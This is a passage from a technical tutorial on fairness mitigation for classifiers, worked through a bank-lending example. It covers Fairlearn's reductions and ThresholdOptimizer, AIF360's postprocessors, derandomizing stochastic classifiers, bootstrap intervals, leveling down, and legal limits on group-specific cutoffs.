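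To include fairness in the score, the search needs each person's group in every validation fold. AIF360's format makes this fairly easy because the groups are in the index of `y`. In Fairlearn, the sensitive feature has to reach both the reduction and the scorer by metadata routing. Senger names Fairlearn among the libraries adopting the routing system, but its reference page for `ExponentiatedGradient` lists no method for requesting `sensitive_features` in `fit`. A plain loop avoids the problem:

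```python
from sklearn.metrics import accuracy_score
from fairlearn.metrics import demographic_parity_difference

# X_fit and X_val are two parts of X_train; likewise for y and A
for C in [0.01, 0.1, 1, 10]:
    model = ExponentiatedGradient(
        LogisticRegression(C=C, max_iter=1000), DemographicParity())
    model.fit(X_fit, y_fit, sensitive_features=A_fit)
    pred = model.predict(X_val, random_state=0)
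    print(C, accuracy_score(y_val, pred),
          demographic_parity_difference(
              y_val, pred, sensitive_features=A_val))
```

The bank can then choose the most accurate model whose gap on the validation data is acceptable. The search takes a lot of compute because each candidate requires a full reduction. At 29 training runs per reduction, as in the Adult example, searching five values of C with five folds takes 725 runs instead of 25.

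The bank can also put the search inside the reduction by passing a `GridSearchCV` object as the base estimator. Each call to the learner then runs its own search on that round's labels and weights. With five values and five folds, each call trains 26 models, including the final refit, so 29 calls train 754 models. This brings the learner closer to the theory's oracle because the search picks the candidate with the fewest weighted errors on held-out data instead of relying on log loss alone.

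`GridSearchCV` works properly as the reduction's estimator only in scikit-learn 1.7 or later. Earlier versions used the weights for training but did not pass them to the scorer unless metadata routing was on. At multipliers of ±0.6, 120 people in the bank's data have flipped labels and a weight of only 0.2, while 80 people have a weight of 2.2. An unweighted score counts them all equally, so models would score well mostly by matching the flipped labels.

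## Adjusting a trained model's decisions by postprocessing

Postprocessing avoids the repeated training runs that a reduction needs. The bank keeps its existing model and changes only the rule that turns scores into decisions. Fairlearn has one class for this, `ThresholdOptimizer`, which follows the method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). In this method, the rule may use only a person's score, their group and a random draw. To find the best such rule, the bank needs each past borrower's score, group and outcome, but not the features behind the score.

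Suppose the bank's original model gives its 200 past borrowers these scores, which are estimated chances of repayment:

| Score | Group A: repaid / defaulted | Group B: repaid / defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| 80% | 0 / 0 | 24 / 6 |
| 62.5% | 10 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| 40% | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
| 30% | 12 / 28 | 3 / 7 |
| 20% | 0 / 0 | 11 / 44 |
| 0% | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups. A cutoff of 50% for everyone gives the original decisions, with selection rates of 56% and 30%.

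### Equal selection rates by mixing thresholds

For demographic parity, `ThresholdOptimizer` first tries every possible cutoff in each group and plots the resulting accuracy against the selection rate. Using one cutoff part of the time and another the rest of the time can give any point on the straight line between them, so the method keeps only the upper hull, where no mixture of cutoffs gives higher accuracy at the same selection rate. It then searches these curves for the shared selection rate that gives the highest overall accuracy across both groups.

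| Common selection rate | Correct decisions, group A | Correct decisions, group B | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 71.5 | 77 | 148.5 |
| 40% | 76 | 75 | 151 |
| 45% | 77.25 | 73 | 150.25 |

The best rate is 40%. (The fractions are averages over random draws.) In group A, the bank can reach 40% exactly by approving only people with a score of 95%. Group B has no such cutoff. One cutoff selects 35% of the group and the next selects 45%, so the method uses each half the time:

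0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 45% = 40%

People in group B who score 40% or more always get the loan, those who score 30% get it half the time, and those who score 20% never do. The random draw affects only 10 of the 100 people in the group. Overall accuracy falls from 79% to 75.5%.

Fairlearn's postprocessing guide gives a real example in which a model that predicts hospital readmission must have equal true positive rates for women and men. The resulting rule flags every woman with a score above 0.110 and no woman with a score below 0.096. It flags women with scores between those cutoffs with probability 0.371. The cutoffs for men are 0.104 and 0.099, and the rule flags men with scores between them with probability 0.002.

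Hardt and colleagues showed that true positive rate parity needs no randomness if the scores are continuous, because each group then has a cutoff that gives exactly the required rate. With real data, the scores take a limited number of values, so matching the rates exactly usually requires some randomness.

### Equalized odds and ignored scores

Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups, so `ThresholdOptimizer` uses a different graph. For each group, it plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff, which gives the group's ROC curve. It can also reach any point between the curve's hull and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Approving applicants at random, regardless of score, gives a point on the diagonal because it approves reliable borrowers and defaulters at the same rate.

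Both groups have to end up at the same point, so it must be one that both can reach. If one group's curve is below the other's everywhere, the best common point is on the lower curve. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a lender can do better only by improving its predictions for the group it predicts worst.

Suppose that with another model, the best common point is a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.6. One group's curve passes through this point. The other group's curve reaches a true positive rate of 0.75 at the same false positive rate, so the method has to make its decisions less accurate. It does this by ignoring the score for a random share of the group, p, and approving those people with probability 0.2:

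p × 0.2 + (1 − p) × 0.75 = 0.6

The solution is p = 0.15 ÷ 0.55, or about 27%. The false positive rate stays at 0.2 because both parts of the mixture have that rate. Even the applicant with the best score in this group now has a 22% chance of refusal, and the applicant with the worst score has a 5% chance of approval. The other group gains nothing from this, an effect philosophers call leveling down.

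Fairlearn stores the share p as `p_ignore` and the approval probability as `prediction_constant`. The complete rule for a group is

chance of a positive prediction = p_ignore × c + (1 − p_ignore) × (p₀ × [score passes cutoff 0] + p₁ × [score passes cutoff 1])

where c is the constant, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of using each cutoff, and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When Fairlearn's guide applies equalized odds across race in the hospital data, the ignored share is 44.5% for Asian patients, 31.1% for Hispanic patients, 10.7% for African American patients and 7.1% for Caucasian patients. The rule flags the patients whose scores it ignores with probability 0.511. A hospital would have to explain why it disregards the predictions for nearly half of its Asian patients.

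### Running ThresholdOptimizer

With the data split into parts as before, the bank could run the method like this:

```python
from fairlearn.postprocessing import ThresholdOptimizer

scorer = LogisticRegression(max_iter=1000).fit(X_fit, y_fit)

model = ThresholdOptimizer(
    estimator=scorer,
    constraints="demographic_parity",
    objective="accuracy_score",
    predict_method="predict_proba",
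    prefit=True)
model.fit(X_val, y_val, sensitive_features=A_val)
decisions = model.predict(X_test, sensitive_features=A_test,
                          random_state=0)
```

Setting `prefit=True` makes the class use the trained model as it is. With the default, `False`, the class trains the model and then chooses the cutoffs from the same data. A flexible model can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its scores on that data misrepresent the errors it will make on new applicants. Choosing the cutoffs on held-out data, as above, avoids this.

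The `objective` can be accuracy or balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. For every constraint except equalized odds, it can also be the selection rate, the true positive rate or the true negative rate. The class does not support control features.

`ThresholdOptimizer` originally enforced its constraints exactly. Since version 0.13.0, the bank can set a tolerance with the `tol` parameter. Fairlearn's reference page defines it as the largest allowed range of the rate across all groups, so `tol=0.05` limits the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates to five percentage points. This is easier to interpret than `difference_bound` in the reductions, which compares each group with the overall rate. At that tolerance, the bank's best solution approves 40% of group A and 35% of group B. Accuracy rises to 76.5%, and the bank no longer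 needs a random draw.

Setting `tol` with equalized odds causes an error. socialfoundations' *Constraints* documents a separate Python package that accepts a tolerance for equalized odds, measured as the distance between the groups' points on the ROC graph. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention* (2025) uses the same hulls to handle several fairness constraints at once.

### AIF360's equalized odds method

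AIF360's `EqOddsPostprocessing` uses only the model's final decisions, not its scores. For each of two groups, it calculates the probability of keeping an approval and the probability of changing a refusal to an approval. Hardt and colleagues showed that a small linear program can find the best four probabilities. In IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py*, the program maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, summed over the two groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

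The bank's original decisions have true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% in group A and 60% and 10% in group B. The linear program gives this solution:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals withdrawn at random | 21.9% | 0% |
| Refusals reversed at random | 0% | 6.25% |
| True positive rate afterwards | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate afterwards | 15.6% | 15.6% |

The error rate rises from 21% to 26.6%. With the scores, `ThresholdOptimizer` could give both groups a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, for an error rate of 25%. It does better because it can withdraw loans from people with lower scores first, while AIF360's method has to choose at random among all the approved people in a group.

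The code applies these probabilities to whole batches rather than drawing separately for each person. It multiplies the number of approvals in a batch by the probability, rounds down, and changes that many decisions. It withdraws 12 of the 56 approvals in group A, but none in a batch with four approvals, because 4 × 0.219 = 0.88 rounds down to zero. If the bank scores its applicants one at a time, the method never changes a decision in this example, and the original disparity remains.

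### Calibrated equalized odds

Withdrawing approvals at random does not give the bank a usable estimate of anyone's chance of repayment. AIF360's `CalibratedEqOddsPostprocessing` is for users who need the adjusted scores to stay calibrated. It follows Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), whose paper *On Fairness and Calibration* uses generalized error rates, calculated from scores instead of decisions. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people who defaulted, and the generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people who repaid.

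| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized false positive rate | 35.1% | 28.2% |
| Generalized false negative rate | 23.4% | 42.3% |

Pleiss and colleagues proved that if base rates differ, calibrated scores can equalize only one such rate, or one weighted combination of the two, unless the predictions are perfect. For calibrated scores, the two rates in a group are tied together:

generalized false negative rate = generalized false positive rate × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

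Each group's base rate therefore determines the ratio between its two error rates. Two groups with different ratios can match on both error rates only if both are zero.

To equalize one rate, the method takes the group with the lower rate and replaces a random share α of its scores with the group's base rate. The adjusted scores stay calibrated, because people chosen at random do repay at the base rate on average. The share is

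α = (higher rate − lower rate) ÷ (rate from using only the base rate − lower rate)

where the denominator refers to the group with the lower rate. Suppose the bank equalizes generalized false positive rates. Group B has the lower rate, and giving everyone in group B a score of 40% would raise it to 40%. The method therefore replaces a share of (35.1 − 28.2) ÷ (40 − 28.2), or about 59%, of group B's scores with 40%.

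The bank would probably be unhappy with the resulting decisions, because they widen the gap in false positive rates that it wanted to close. AIF360's version 0.2.3 source code turns the adjusted scores into decisions with a default threshold of 50%, so everyone with a replaced score is refused. Group B's selection rate falls from 30% to about 12%. Its false positive rate in actual decisions falls from 10% to 4%, while group A's stays at 20%. This happens because the method equalizes average scores, and applying a threshold does not preserve that equality.

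The bank cannot equalize generalized false negative rates. Group B's rate is 42.3%, but even scoring everyone in group A at the base rate of 60% would raise group A's rate only to 40%. The formula gives α = 1.14, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The code from version 0.2.3 does not check for this, so it replaces every score in group A with 60%, and the default threshold then approves the whole group.

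The default setting, `cost_constraint="weighted"`, leads to the same result. It averages a group's two generalized rates and multiplies the average by the group's default rate. For perfectly calibrated scores, this equals half the generalized false negative rate, so "weighted" and "fnr" replace the same share of scores. A user should calculate α before trusting the output.

Pleiss and colleagues had mixed results on real data. On the Adult census data, they could equalize generalized false negative rates between women and men, but the gap in false positive rates grew. On heart disease data, the combined costs for middle-aged and older adults were already almost equal, so little had to change. For COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, no solution existed. They also object to their own algorithm because it achieves equality only by making predictions worse for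 randomly chosen members of one group. But they show that if calibration is required, no other method can achieve equality with fewer errors. They recommend collecting more data or better features for the group with the higher error cost.

### Reject option classification

AIF360's `RejectOptionClassification` decides uncertain cases by group, without random draws. Within a margin around the threshold, it approves everyone in the unprivileged group and refuses everyone in the privileged group. The online textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* explains that in other settings, a reject option means passing uncertain cases to another process, such as a human reviewer.

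The result is the same as using a separate threshold for each group. With a threshold of 50% and a margin of 15 points, the bank would approve applicants in group A who score above 65% and applicants in group B who score above 35%. It would approve 40% of group A and 35% of group B, with an accuracy of 76.5%. `ThresholdOptimizer` finds the same solution with a tolerance of five points. Reject option classification is less flexible because it cannot mix thresholds to match a rate exactly, and it always gives the lower threshold to the unprivileged group.

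The older interface searches for the threshold and margin. By default, it tries 100 thresholds with 50 margins each and keeps the pair with the highest balanced accuracy among those that limit the disparity to five points in either direction. The user can measure disparity as the difference in selection rates, the difference in true positive rates or the average odds difference. The average odds difference is the riskiest choice because opposite gaps can cancel out. In AIF360's source code, `fit` runs the search, although the reference page describes it as doing nothing for this method.

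In the newer interface, `fit` on `RejectOptionClassifier` does no optimization. The class uses a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1 unless the user sets others, and AIF360 provides `RejectOptionClassifierCV` to search for these values. A bank that switches interfaces without noticing this would get an arbitrary margin with no fairness target.

According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification* page, the method also cannot correct bias in confident predictions outside the margin, and it depends on scores that measure uncertainty well. If a model gives reliable borrowers in group B scores of 10%, a margin of 15 points around 50% does not include them.

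| Method | What it needs to fit | What it returns | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn `ThresholdOptimizer` | Features, outcomes, groups and a model | Decisions | Usually |
| AIF360 equalized odds | Outcomes, groups and decisions | Decisions | Yes |
| AIF360 calibrated equalized odds | Outcomes, groups and calibrated scores | Scores and decisions | Yes |
| AIF360 reject option | Outcomes, groups and scores | Decisions | No |

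Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer` gives each group its own cutoffs. AIF360's methods compare exactly two groups, so a bank with five racial categories has to merge them into two. In AIF360's newer interface, the postprocessors take a model's predictions as input, and a wrapper called `PostProcessingMeta` can combine the model and the postprocessor. According to AIF360's reference page, the wrapper holds out 25% of the training data by default to fit the postprocessor, which prevents the overfitting problem described above.

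### What the scores and the data have to provide

Postprocessing can only use information already in the scores. If the scores for one group are no better than noise, that group's ROC curve is the diagonal, and equalized odds forces every other group onto the diagonal too, so the bank's decisions would be no better than chance for any group.

Even a good model gives the postprocessor little information if it returns only yes or no, because each group's curve then has just one useful point. Fairlearn's class used these yes-or-no decisions for classifiers by default until version 0.10, which changed the default to probabilities where the model offers them. On older versions, the bank should set `predict_method="predict_proba"` itself.

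If the bank sets `flip=True`, the class can also use rules that approve people with scores below a cutoff. Such a rule for a group is another warning sign, because it means higher scores do not reliably indicate better borrowers in that group. Fairlearn's developers recommend inspecting these cases.

With ideal scores, postprocessing has a strong guarantee. Hardt and colleagues proved that if each score is the true chance of repayment given the person's features and group, some rule based only on score and group is as accurate as any classifier that satisfies equalized odds. No retraining could beat it. For imperfect scores, they proved that the extra error is at most

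2√2 × d

where d measures the difference between the actual scores and the ideal ones. It is the largest gap, over all cutoffs, groups and outcomes, between the shares of people whom the two sets of scores place above the cutoff. A d of 0.05 still allows up to 14 percentage points of extra error, so the bound is reassuring only for very accurate scores.

Accurate scores still do not show why two groups differ. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics for score, group and outcome. In one, the score depends partly on a feature that is only a stand-in for the group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score depends only on wealth, which directly determines whether people repay and differs between groups. Many people would judge these situations differently, but a postprocessor makes the same correction in both, so the bank has to investigate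 the cause separately.

The sensitive feature must also be available for each new applicant, because the rule differs by group. `ThresholdOptimizer` requires it in every call to `predict`, whereas a reduction needs it only during training if the bank leaves it out of the model's inputs. Needing the feature for each applicant can rule out postprocessing in consumer lending. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as the monitoring data that lenders must collect for home loans.

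### Different cutoffs for different groups under the law

Under the demographic parity rule above, the bank refuses an applicant from group A who has a 62.5% chance of repaying and approves half of the applicants from group B who have a 30% chance. Group membership alone decides which cutoff applies. Fairlearn's guide warns that one might argue this is disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law.

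Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other traits in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is more explicit about hiring. It prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoff scores for them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Using different cutoffs is close to what `ThresholdOptimizer` does, so an employer whose scoring model counts as such a test would face a serious legal obstacle to using it.

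In EU law, direct discrimination means treating one person less favorably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 and a 2004 directive on sex equality apply to services offered to the public. Outside a few listed exceptions, a company generally cannot justify direct discrimination by showing a legitimate aim. Accurate statistics do not justify it either. In its *Test-Achats* ruling of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums.

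Both directives let member states take positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race or sex. But they give this option to states, so a bank can't assume that its group-specific cutoffs qualify. A reduction trained without the group column as a feature applies the same rule to everyone with the same features. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the bank still used group membership to choose the rule.

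### When correcting a good model works badly

A threshold cannot change how a model ranks people within a group. In the bank's data, the second model from the reduction example approved 54% of group B, including 36 reliable borrowers. If the bank instead applied thresholds to the original scores to approve 54% of group B, it would approve only about 31 reliable borrowers, because the original model ranks people in that group less accurately.

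Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* how large this kind of loss can be. In one version of their example, half of all applicants repay. 95% of the people who repay are in group A, and 95% of those who default are in group B. Each applicant also has a good or bad credit record, which matches the outcome 90% of the time in both groups.

A model that minimizes the number of errors ignores the credit record and approves everyone in group A and no one in group B, because this is wrong only 5% of the time. A postprocessor that receives these decisions and the group can't use the decisions to tell apart people in the same group. It can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same decision or by approving people at random with the same probability in both groups. Either way, the error rate is 50%. Approving everyone with a good credit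 record would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of 10%.

This does not contradict the guarantee for ideal scores, because the model in the example returns decisions instead of probabilities. A model that estimated the true chance of repayment would use both pieces of information:

| Group | Credit record | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 99% |
| A | Bad | 68% |
| B | Good | 32% |
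| B | Bad | 1% |

With cutoffs of 80% for group A and 20% for group B, the postprocessor would approve exactly the people with good records. An unrestricted model trained with log loss or squared error learns such probabilities if it has enough data. The failure can therefore occur only with a loss that does not produce probabilities, such as the error count or the hinge loss used in support vector machines.

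The second cause of failure is a restricted model. Woodworth and colleagues showed that if a linear model may use only one feature, training selects group membership and drops the credit record, even with squared error. A penalty that keeps coefficients small can have the same effect. The postprocessor then cannot use the scores to tell reliable borrowers from defaulters within a group. A bank that wants to postprocess its model should therefore avoid heavy regularization and let the model use all the features that predict repayment.

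Both examples also depend on the group, or a close substitute for it, being the model's most predictive input. They prove that postprocessing can fail badly, but not that it usually does. André Cruz and Moritz Hardt later tested that question on real data.

Woodworth and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches. The bank would train a model on half of its data under an approximate equalized odds constraint, then use the other half to correct the remaining disparity by postprocessing. They proved that this procedure uses data as efficiently as any method can, up to constant factors. They also proved that the first step is computationally intractable in general, so the bank would need an approximation, such as a reduction built around an ordinary learner.

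## Checking a mitigated model before it is used

The bank should test the mitigated model on records it did not use to retrain the model or change its cutoffs. A disparity near zero in the toolkit's own output is not enough, because the decisions may be partly random, the measured gap may be mostly noise, and the bank may have closed the gap by refusing more borrowers who would have repaid. A model that passes these tests can still fail later if the applicants change.

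### Randomness in individual decisions

The quickest check is to call `predict` twice on the same table without setting `random_state` and count the decisions that differ. Fairlearn's `ExponentiatedGradient` draws one of its stored models for each applicant on each call. If models with a combined probability of 0.7 approve an applicant, two calls disagree with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

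Even with a fixed `random_state`, an applicant can get a different prediction if their data moves to another row of the table, because the random numbers are assigned by row position.

The bank can take the draw out of its checks by computing each applicant's chance of approval from the stored models and their weights:

```python
prob = sum(model.weights_[t] * m.predict(X_test)
           for t, m in enumerate(model.predictors_))
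```

The average of `prob` within a group is the selection rate the group would have over many draws. An applicant's result depends on chance if their `prob` is strictly between 0 and 1, so counting these applicants shows how much the randomness matters.

Approving everyone whose probability is above 50% removes the randomness but loses the guarantee. Take the earlier mixture, which uses the bank's original model 40% of the time and the second model 60%. Suppose that in group B the second model approves everyone the original approves and 24 more people, and that in group A it refuses 16 people the original approves.

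| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, on average | 46.4% | 44.4% | 2 points |
| Approve if probability is above 50% | 40% | 54% | 14 points |

The 24 disputed applicants in group B each have a 60% chance of approval, which is above the cutoff, so all of them are approved. The 16 in group A each have a 40% chance, which is below it, so all of them are refused. These decisions are the same as the second model's.

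*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) proves that a 50% cutoff can change a group's rate by at most the group's average of min(p, 1 − p), where p is each person's chance of approval. Group B reaches this limit, at 24% × 0.4 = 9.6 points. More data does not shrink the error. If everyone had a 51% chance, the cutoff would approve everyone, no matter how many people there were.

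### Whether to accept random decisions

The arguments against randomized models are mostly practical. Cotter and colleagues list ethical objections, the difficulty of debugging and testing a model that changes its answers, and the risk that people will try again until they get the result they want. In their example, a spammer sends hundreds of copies of a message to get past a filter that catches 99% of them. An applicant with a 60% chance of a loan who applies three times has a 94% chance of at least one approval. Randomness also conflicts with individual fairness, because the same person can get different results.

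On the other hand, people often accept a lottery as fair if they accept how it works, whatever their own result. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) also shows that for some performance measures a randomized classifier can beat every deterministic one, which can happen when many people share the same score. When people change their features to get a better decision, the best randomized rule is never worse than the best deterministic one, according to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025). This is because a randomized rule can put all its probability on a single model. However, this guarantee applies to the best possible mixture, which a toolkit may not find.

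Where the randomness comes from probably matters more to the bank than whether there is any. `ThresholdOptimizer` chose at random among ten people in group B who all had a score of 30%. That is easier to explain to a refused applicant than a random choice between two models whose predictions differ on who is creditworthy.

### Making the classifier deterministic

A better replacement for the draw is hashing, which turns a person's features into a fixed number between 0 and 1 that looks random. The bank approves the applicant if that number is below `prob`. The same features always give the same decision, and across a large group about 60% of the people with a 60% chance get the loan. Cotter and colleagues proved that the error in each group's rate shrinks as the data spread over more distinct feature combinations. Some error remains if many people share identical features and an uncertain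 result, because any deterministic rule must give them all the same decision.

"On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic" compares two ways to replace a randomized model with a deterministic one, a 50% cutoff and hashing. The tests used six data sets and linear models trained to give a protected group and the whole population similar ROC curves. On the law school test data, the cutoff changed the fairness measure by 0.11 and hashing changed it by 0.03. The cutoff did poorly on three of the six data sets, while hashing stayed close to the randomized model on all of them.

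Applicants can still get around hashing by reapplying with a small change, since reporting one more dollar of income produces a new number and perhaps a new decision. The bank could prevent this by hashing a permanent customer number instead. It would still have to measure the gap between groups again afterwards, because a fixed assignment is only one random draw. With 24 disputed people in a group of 100, the group's selection rate has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points around its intended value. With 10,000 people and the same share in dispute, the standard deviation is 0.24 points.

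Hashing still gives similar people unrelated numbers, as Cotter and colleagues acknowledged. They proposed grouping similar people into clusters and dividing each cluster among the stored models in proportion to the models' weights. This matched the randomized model with fewer, larger bins than hashing needed, but someone has to define "similar".

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, took up this weakness and proved that hashing can be almost as bad for individual fairness as flipping a coin for each person. They also analyzed a much simpler rule. The bank draws one number r, once, and approves everyone whose probability is at least r. This preserves individual fairness as well as any method can, but the group rates can end up far from their targets:

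| Value of r | Chance | Who gets a loan | Group A minus group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | 40% | Anyone either model approves | +2 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | Anyone the second model approves | −14 points |
| Above 0.6 | 40% | Only people both models approve | +10 points |

The gap averages the promised 2 points, but the bank gets the gap in whichever row it draws. Wu and colleagues' own method is a compromise that uses a locality-sensitive hash, a function that tends to give similar people the same number. It keeps group rates close to their targets with only a modest loss of individual fairness, if the chosen measure of similarity has such a hash.

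Another option is to train one last model with the reduction's final multipliers. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) suggests this when some loss of accuracy or a mild violation is acceptable. In the two-model example the violation would not be mild, because the last training run can only return one of the two models, which have gaps of 26 and 14 points.

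### Sampling error

A model that meets a fairness constraint on its training data may violate it on new applicants, especially in small groups. The online tutorial *Fairness-Aware Classification* shows this with records from the COMPAS risk tool. On validation data, the error rates of an ordinary logistic regression differed by up to 23 percentage points between African-American and Caucasian defendants. `ThresholdOptimizer` reduced the gaps in both false positive and false negative rates to less than one point on the training data, but on the validation data the false negative rates were 63% and 55%, a gap of 8 points.

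Validation results contain noise as well. Suppose the bank's test set includes 100 reliable borrowers from one group and the model approves 60 of them. The 95% interval for the true positive rate is about

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.60 ± 0.10

Fairlearn's default bound of 0.01 is a tenth of that margin, so the bank cannot verify that the model satisfies it. Measuring the rate to within one point would take about 9,200 reliable borrowers from that group. The margin is wider for the gap between two groups, because both rates are uncertain. With 100 reliable borrowers in each group, it is about 14 points.

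Fairlearn's `MetricFrame` can estimate such intervals by bootstrapping. It draws people from the test set with replacement to build many new sets of the same size, computes every metric on each, and reports the quantiles the user asks for.

```python
from fairlearn.metrics import (MetricFrame, selection_rate,
                               true_positive_rate)

frame = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"selected": selection_rate, "tpr": true_positive_rate},
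    y_true=y_test, y_pred=decisions, sensitive_features=A_test,
    n_boot=1000, ci_quantiles=[0.025, 0.975], random_state=0)

low, high = frame.by_group_ci              # interval for each group
gap_low, gap_high = frame.difference_ci()  # interval for the gap
```

Fairlearn's guide *Confidence Interval Estimation* describes around 100 bootstrap samples as usually reasonable. A 95% interval depends on the few most extreme samples, so 1,000 is safer, and it takes little extra computation because the model doesn't have to be retrained. In the guide's example, a group of seven people has a selection rate of 71%, and the middle 68% of the bootstrap results range from 50% to 89%.

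Two groups may differ even if their intervals overlap, so overlap is not evidence of parity. The interval for the gap is also biased upward, because `difference()` subtracts the lowest rate from the highest and can never be negative. If two groups of 100 reliable borrowers each had the same true rate of 60%, the measured gap would still average about 5.5 points.

A sound rule is to accept the model only if the upper end of the interval is below the largest gap the bank tolerates. For a tolerance of 5 points, this takes roughly 740 reliable borrowers in each group, even if the measured gap is zero. A bank with fewer should report that it has too little data to tell whether the gap is within its tolerance.

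Bootstrapping also assumes that the test set resembles the population. Borrowers with known outcomes are people the bank has already lent to, so they may differ from future applicants, and drawing more bootstrap samples can't reveal this. Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* release fixed the bootstrap for missing sensitive features, so older versions are unsafe when some people's group is unknown.

The intervals describe one finished model, and retraining adds more variation. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) reports an experiment on HELOC, a data set about home equity credit, that repeated the same procedure 10,000 times: draw 1,000 records and train a support vector machine. Fairness varied widely with the sample. The paper proposes reporting the worst disparity over all populations close to the observed sample. In the experiment, this figure was usually higher than the true disparity, which suits a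 cautious bank.

### Leveling down

If the bank has enough data and the gap really is small, it should then compare each group's rates before and after mitigation. The gap alone does not show leveling down, where the better-off group loses and the other gains nothing.

The table below illustrates the choice using the bank's original scores. Each row shows the most accurate rule of its kind that the bank can build from those scores with a separate, possibly mixed, cutoff for each group.

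| Rule | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Error rate | Loans per 200 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff | 80% | 60% | 21% | 86 |
| Equal true positive rates | 65% | 65% | 23.3% | 77 |
| At least 70% in each group | 80% | 70% | 22.8% | 98 |
| At least 80% in each group | 80% | 80% | 28% | 116 |

Equality reduces the number of reliable borrowers approved in group A by nine and increases it in group B by two. The rule with a 70% minimum approves more reliable borrowers in both groups than equality does, and it makes fewer errors. But it leaves a 10-point gap between the groups, so a constraint on the gap would rule it out.

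Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that group fairness methods normally close a gap partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. A parity constraint requires two rates to be equal but does not specify the level, so the method settles on the level that keeps accuracy highest. Closing the gap loses the least accuracy when the method changes the decisions the model is least sure about, in both groups. Raising only the lower group's rate would mean overturning decisions the model is more confident about.

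They checked this on the toolkits' own examples. They ran Fairlearn's quick start code, which applies exponentiated gradient to decision trees on the Adult census data, and raised the maximum depth from 4 to 10 so that the trees could tell the groups apart. They constrained selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. AIF360's Reweighing had the same effect on German credit data. Some of AIF360's other code samples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data.

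One group gained in all these results, so they do not prove that the other group's loss was unnecessary, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this. Their stronger evidence comes from a demonstration on the Adult dataset with minimum rate constraints, which require every group's rate to reach a minimum instead of requiring equal rates. As they raised the minimum selection rate, the lower group's rate rose until it met the other group's, and then both rose together. Parity therefore did not require lowering either group's selection rate, but it did reduce accuracy, and they showed the result only on training data.

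How much leveling down matters depends on what the model distributes. In cancer screening, lowering the detection rate for white patients does nothing for Black patients and leaves more cancers untreated. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept leveling down in some other cases, such as when it removes an entrenched advantage in access to something scarce. They also accept it as a temporary protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licenses until the courts resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. But they doubt that an automatic adjustment to a classifier can be justified in either of these ways, because nobody involved has stated the larger goal the loss is supposed to serve.

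Later work has mostly questioned the remedy. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) objects that "leveling up" does not specify what should be above the minimum, just as equality does not specify what should be equal. The bank would have to choose between a floor for selection rates and a floor for true positive rates, and justify the level it set. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the equality requirement but adds a baseline for each group, which rules out solutions that push the better-off group below its baseline.

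A harder objection is that resources are limited. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) raises the question of why an organization shouldn't select everyone if refusal is the harm. The usual answer is that it can't afford to. In the table, meeting the 70% minimum takes 98 loans, while the original model made 86. If the bank has money for only 86, some of group B's gain must come from group A, and group A's loss is then a transfer rather than leveling down.

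An audit found this risk in a deployed system as well. After a legal settlement, Meta changed its delivery of certain ads to make their audiences more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system improved on the settlement's own measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement did not require Meta to keep the total number of views from falling.

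Among the constraints for Fairlearn's reductions, only bounded group loss sets a minimum standard of this kind, so the bank would have to write its own constraint to set a minimum selection rate or true positive rate. Postprocessing makes this easier because the bank can lower one group's cutoff until that group reaches the minimum, without changing the other group's cutoff. The legal objections to separate cutoffs apply to this rule too.

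### Changes in the population after deployment

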